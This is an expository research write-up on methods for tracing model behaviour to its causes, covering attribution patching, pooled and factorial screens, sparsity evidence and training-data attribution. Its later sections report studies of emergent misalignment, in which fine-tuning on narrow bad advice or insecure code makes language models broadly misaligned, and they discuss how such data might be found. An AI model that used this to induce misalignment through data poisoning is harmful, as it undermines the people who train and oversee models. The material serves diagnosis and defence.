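Gradients can score all the candidates at once. *Attribution patching* estimates the effect of replacing a part's activity as

(replacement activity − original activity) · gradient of the response.

For each pair of prompts, this takes two forward passes and one backward pass, however many candidates there are. Even an ideal pooled search would take more computation, since it needs 74 tests.

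Kramár and colleagues compared attribution patching with three pooled methods on ordinary text completion tasks, using models with up to 12 billion parameters. One pooled method replaced random subsets of parts, another replaced fixed blocks, and the third split large blocks into smaller ones. To find the most important parts and confirm them one at a time, the pooled methods needed fewer passes than testing every part in random order, but attribution patching needed the fewest.

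Guo and colleagues removed autoencoder features one at a time. Among removals that had any effect, gradients correctly predicted the direction of the effect in 91% to 97% of cases, compared with 17% to 35% for correlations. Correlations scored low partly because they often implied no effect, which counted as wrong. When sets of up to ten features were removed on new prompts, the sets chosen by gradient had larger effects than those chosen by correlation for every model and task.

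A gradient describes a small change, though, and switching a feature off can be a large one. When Guo and colleagues added a feature at five times its highest observed activity, the predictions were usually off by more than half. Kramár and colleagues identify two ways in which gradients can miss an important part:

- An attention head may already be focused so strongly on one word that a small change has no effect, while a full replacement would redirect it.
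- A part may raise the response directly and lower it through later layers. If the two effects nearly cancel, a small error in either can make the estimate far too low.

They offer a partial remedy for each, then use pooled tests to check what may still be missing. After setting aside the 1,024 highest-scoring parts, they replace random subsets of the rest. Comparing subsets with and without each part gives an upper limit, at a chosen confidence level, on the largest effect that the gradients missed. The calculation assumes that effects roughly add, so it could still miss two parts that back each other up.

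The investigator also needs pooled tests to confirm the final suspects, since gradient scores for single features don't measure the effect of turning several off together. With five suspects, the investigator can try all 32 combinations of on and off. Quirke did this for each set of five heads and found that some sets depended mostly on one head, while in others all five contributed.

### Features behind misaligned answers

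The most direct evidence on unsafe behavior comes from work on emergent misalignment, the broad misbehavior that can follow fine-tuning on narrow bad data. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) narrowed a large set of autoencoder features to the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment in GPT-4o. Adding any of these features to the normal model's activity made its answers more misaligned. Subtracting them reduced misalignment in models fine-tuned on insecure code or obviously wrong advice. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) tries to prevent emergent misalignment by blocking such features.

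These interventions provide stronger evidence than a correlation, but adding or subtracting a feature is not the same as switching it off. Subtraction can push the feature's activity past zero, so it might suppress misbehavior that the feature did not cause. Testing one feature at a time also does not show whether several features are redundant or act only together.

A factorial experiment could help answer both questions. Ten features fit into the twelve-run Plackett-Burman design, with one column left over to help estimate the noise. In each run, the investigator would zero about half of the ten features in the misaligned model and measure the rate of bad answers, along with performance on harmless tasks. Even with the twelve mirror-image runs added and 1,000 answers per run, the experiment would require 24,000 answers and no retraining.

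## Are the causes usually few?

Every saving described so far depends on sparsity, the assumption that there are few causes. This can mean that few candidates matter, that few combinations matter, or that a few effects are large and many are small. Different methods need different versions of the assumption.

| What is few | Example | Methods that rely on it |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 3 of 1,000 documents matter and the rest have no effect | Standard group testing |
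| Combinations | The response is a sum of 50 contributions from single candidates, pairs and triples | Complex group testing, sparse Möbius and Fourier transforms, SPEX, ProxySPEX |
| Large effects | 3 documents add 4 points each and the other 997 add 0.02 points each | Half-normal plots, Lenth's method, the Lasso |

A Plackett-Burman design needs none of these to estimate main effects, because it has more runs than factors. It does need interactions to be small, and it needs a separate measure of the noise if many effects are real.

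In the last example in the table, a yes-or-no group test fails because the small effects alone give any pool of 250 documents a 5% rate of bad outputs. A regression still works because, when each run includes a random half of the documents, the small effects add about 10 points every time, varying by only 0.3 points between runs. The Lasso could therefore find the three large causes. But removing them would lower the rate only from 32% to 20%, because the other 997 documents together contribute more.

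### How many factors matter in ordinary experiments?

Li, Sudarsanam and Frey (2006) reanalyzed 113 sets of results from published experiments, mostly in engineering, that tested every combination of their factors. Using Lenth's method, they found that 41% of main effects, 11% of two-factor interactions and 7% of three-factor interactions were active, meaning that they stood out from the noise.

In *A Meta Analysis of Response Surface Designs*, Weese, Ockuly and colleagues compared those figures with their own sample of 134 papers from 1990 to 2014. They found that an even higher share of effects was active: 58% of main effects and 21% of two-factor interactions. This is unsurprising, because researchers typically run response surface experiments to fine-tune a process, often after dropping the factors that don't matter.

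At a rate of 41%, four or five of the office assistant's eleven instructions would matter. That rate is above 36.9%, the point at which group testing stops saving tests in the worst case. The few real examples in language models fall on both sides of that limit. xAI blamed three of Grok's eleven added instructions (27%), while four of Sengupta's five changes to a small model (80%) had an effect.

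These shares come from short lists of factors chosen because they seemed likely to matter. Most of the experiments that Li and colleagues reanalyzed had only three or four factors. Nobody chooses 1,000 training documents that way, so the surveys provide little evidence about how sparse the causes are in a long, unselected list.

The share of active effects also depends on the amount of data. A post on the user forum for JMP, a statistics program, points out that with enough runs, many or even most effects become statistically significant. The post treats sparsity as a matter of finding the largest effects.

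The surveys support the assumptions about interactions more strongly. In both, the median main effect was about four times as large as the median two-factor interaction. Li and colleagues found that an interaction was active 33% of the time when both of its factors had active main effects, 4.5% of the time when one did, and 0.5% of the time when neither did. Only about 5% of the active interactions that Weese and colleagues found were between two factors without active main effects. A search limited to interactions where at least one factor has an active main effect would therefore miss few active interactions, at least in experiments like these.

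JMP's *Principles and Guidelines for Experimental Design* recommends at least twice as many runs as there are effects likely to be significant. At the rates from the 2006 survey, eleven factors should have four or five main effects and about six two-factor interactions, so the guideline calls for at least 21 runs. The twelve-run design is too small, but adding its mirror image brings the total to 24.

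### Thousands of coefficients, 20 inputs

Kang and colleagues measured sparsity in models more directly. They calculated every Möbius coefficient for three kinds of model with about 20 inputs each, one for diagnosing breast cancer, one for rating the sentiment of film reviews and one for answering multiple-choice questions. A model with 20 inputs has 2²⁰ coefficients, or just over a million, but a few thousand were enough to explain nearly all the variation in the output.

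The number of runs a transform needs depends on the number of nonzero coefficients, so a few thousand out of a million, less than 1%, counts as sparse. But all the inputs could still contribute. Twenty inputs form only 1,350 singles, pairs and triples, so a list of 3,000 coefficients could include all of these and 1,650 larger sets.

Counting coefficients can also make a simple cause look complicated, since ten redundant copies of one document produce 1,023 coefficients. An investigator therefore can't infer the number of causes from the number of coefficients, and learns more by checking how many candidates must be removed before the output changes.

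Butler and colleagues found that roughly 200 Fourier coefficients were enough to match the full set extracted from their boosted trees, which looks more like a short list. Their film reviews had 256 to 512 words, so this was less than one coefficient per word. However, the trees only approximated the model. When they used SPEX to explain over 90% of the variation, the share explained kept rising as they kept more coefficients, which is consistent with a few large effects followed by many small ones. The Lasso without interactions stopped improving even with more runs, so a list of important single words was not enough.

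*Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports similar sparsity in larger language models answering multiple-choice questions. The strongest 3% to 5% of interactions nearly reproduced a model's output whichever words the researchers masked. One of their questions has 13 words, which form 16,384 interactions under their method, so even 3% is about 490 interactions. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (2026) also finds a small set of strong interactions in about a dozen models predicting ordinary text.

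But the strong interactions were not stable. Qin and colleagues made trivial changes to the template around a question, such as writing "ANSWERS" instead of "Answers". When this changed the model's answer, about half of the strong interactions reversed sign, and at most 7% kept their sign and approximate size. Even when the answer stayed the same, most interactions reversed sign or changed by more than a factor of two. Interactions among a few words were more stable than those among many. A short list of causes found with one version of a prompt may therefore not apply to another.

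All these measurements come from ordinary tasks. The closest evidence on unsafe behavior is Chidichimo's study of conversations among agents, where removing an average of 2.7 messages prevented most violations. That supports the idea that a single bad decision often has few causes in its context. A tendency learned from thousands of training examples can have many more.

### 5,900 pieces of bad advice

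The clearest counterexample concerns emergent misalignment. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) at the research group EleutherAI asked whether some of the bad training examples that cause it matter more than others. They fine-tuned models on 5,900 examples of wrong or unsafe advice about careers, cars or education. They then asked each model 44 questions, ten times each, and had another model rate the answers from 0 to 9. Answers scoring below 3 counted as misaligned.

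Most of the experiments used OLMo 3 7B. Before this training, more than 95% of its answers were aligned. Afterward, Paulo and colleagues used gradients to estimate each example's influence on the misaligned answers, then retrained the model on different parts of the data. For each filtering experiment they trained 12 models, with different random seeds and data orders. These are the approximate results for career advice:

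| Training data | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| All examples | 45% |
| All but a random 20% | 45% |
| All but the most influential 20% | 40% |
| All but the least influential 20% | Almost 55% |
| A random 5% | Slightly over 45% |
| 5% selected for high misalignment | Up to 60% |
| 5% selected for low misalignment | 20% |

About 295 random examples, or 5% of the data, were enough to produce the full effect, so the dataset contained some 20 separate sets that could each produce it. One percent of the data, or 59 examples, was not enough. But when Paulo and colleagues trained the model on repeats of the most influential 1% for as long as on the full dataset, most of the misalignment returned.

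Removing the least influential examples made the model worse, probably because they had been diluting the more harmful ones. The removed examples were still bad advice, such as one that recommended a beginner's course to a software engineer with 14 years of experience who had asked for advanced training. One of the most influential examples, by contrast, told someone to explain a career gap by claiming to have worked undercover for an intelligence agency.

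No clear line separated causes from harmless examples. Paulo and colleagues sorted the data by influence, divided it into ten equal parts and trained models on each part alone. The most influential tenth produced a misalignment rate about 20 points higher than a random tenth did, and the least influential tenth produced a rate about 20 points lower. Between these extremes, the rate mostly rose with influence. Kowal and colleagues also found that examples in the same category of bad data differed in how much misalignment they caused.

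Different models also did not agree on which examples mattered most. When two copies of the same model were trained with different seeds, their influence rankings had correlations of 0.75 to 0.85. Between different models, the correlations were mostly 0.3 to 0.6 for car advice, and some were negative for career and education advice. Models from the same family did not clearly agree more than others. Filtering generally worked best with scores from the model being trained, so an investigator who screens training data on a smaller model to save compute could end up with the wrong examples.

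The experiment was a hard test for sparsity because every example was bad by design. In a normal investigation, the career advice might be one file among many, and training once without it would show that it was responsible. The causes would then be few if the candidates were files, even though many individual examples contributed.

### What would a pooled screen have found?

Paulo and colleagues did not run a pooled screen, but their results make it possible to work out roughly what one would have returned.

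With inclusion tests, binary splitting would get positive results for the full dataset, a half, a quarter and an eighth. The tests would turn negative once the subset shrank to somewhere between 295 and 59 examples. Binary splitting assumes that if one half tests negative, the cause must be in the other, so it would keep halving until one example was left and identify that as the cause. Training on this example alone would show the mistake. If the investigator set it aside and continued, the search would have to identify about 5,600 examples before the rest tested negative, which would take tens of thousands of trainings.

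Removal tests would fail in the opposite way. Removing a random 20% of the data changes nothing, so every such test would be negative and COMP would clear all 5,900 examples.

Individual effects would be hard to detect by regression because they are tiny. Removing the most influential 20% of the data (1,180 examples) lowered the rate by 5 points, or about 0.004 points per example. With 440 answers per model, the chance error in each run is about 2.4 points, before counting differences between seeds. If effects add and each example is in half of the runs, detecting an effect this small would take about ten million training runs. With any practical number of runs, the Lasso would return either nothing or examples selected by chance.

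The investigators needed far fewer training runs because they did not have to measure examples one at a time. They used gradients to rank the examples, then tested groups of hundreds from the top and bottom of the ranking by retraining. Paulo and colleagues note that this method cannot detect interactions between examples, and *Under the Influence* (2026) found, in small models with the GPT-2 architecture, that interactions play a considerable role even in behaviors chosen because they seemed to depend on specific examples.

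### Signs that the causes are not few

Before starting a screen, the investigator can check whether there are many causes by training on a random 50%, 20%, 5% and 1% of the data and seeing at what size the misbehavior disappears. If there is only one cause, a random 5% of the data will include it one time in 20. For the misbehavior to appear in 95% of such subsets, there must be at least 59 causes if each is enough alone, and more if several have to act together.

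Once the screen is running, three results should make the investigator doubt that the causes are few:

- **The suspects change with the sample.** The investigator can split the runs into two halves and analyze each separately. If each half flags 20 of 1,000 candidates, chance alone would produce an average overlap of 0.4, while strong causes should appear on both lists.
- **The effects shrink on confirmation.** Some shrinkage is normal, so the useful comparison is with a control group of randomly chosen candidates. If removing the suspects changes the behavior no more than removing the control group, the screen has found only noise.
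- **The behavior survives the removal of every suspect.** Paulo and colleagues saw this when they removed the 1,180 most influential examples and 40% of answers were still misaligned.

Each of these has other possible explanations. Suspects can change because the screen had too few runs, or because the Lasso chose a different one of two near-duplicates each time. In either case, merging duplicates and adding runs should make the lists agree, but if there are many causes, the list will keep growing. The random seed can also matter, so *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) proposes measuring how a training example changes the whole range of possible outcomes.

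A behavior that persists after the suspects are removed may still have only a few redundant causes. The investigator can search the remaining candidates, as Wang and colleagues did with TracLLM. If each new search finds more suspects and the rate of misbehavior barely falls, there are probably many causes.

It also helps to test suspected examples on a clean baseline. In the bad-advice experiment, a well-chosen 5% of the data produced more misalignment than the whole dataset, although the model did not need those examples to become misaligned. Deleting such examples can make them look unimportant because others take their place. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) studied how a model declines to answer unanswerable questions, a stand-in for misbehavior. It found that rewriting the responses in influential examples changed this behavior much more than deleting the examples or giving them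 extra weight. Rewriting shows that the examples can steer the model, but not that they caused the original behavior.

### Grouping by source or theme

When there are too many individual causes, the investigator can treat larger units as the candidates, such as files, themes, or the websites and authors suggested earlier. A thousand harmful documents from two websites then count as two causes.

The groups have to differ in a way that affects the behavior. Random groups of bad advice would all look alike, as the random removals showed. Grouping by theme may not work either. Paulo and colleagues had a language model rate each example for qualities such as wrongness, overconfidence and potential harm. The most influential examples tended to be more overconfident and more clearly wrong, but choosing training data by these ratings changed the misalignment rate less than choosing it by influence.

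Source labels are easier to obtain and less open to interpretation. *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs* (2026) counts how often the most influential example comes from each source of training data. It studies models' stated confidence rather than unsafe behavior, and warns that looking only at the most influential examples can be misleading.

The screen may also need a different design if any tenth of the data is enough to cause the misbehavior, because runs that include half of the groups will nearly all give similar results. Training on one group at a time is more informative, and with ten groups and three seeds it takes only 30 training runs.

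In exchange, the investigator loses detail. A positive result for a website does not show which of its pages caused the harm, and deleting the whole site may remove useful data. Opposite effects can also cancel within a group, so the investigator might wrongly clear a website that supplied equal amounts of the most and least influential advice.
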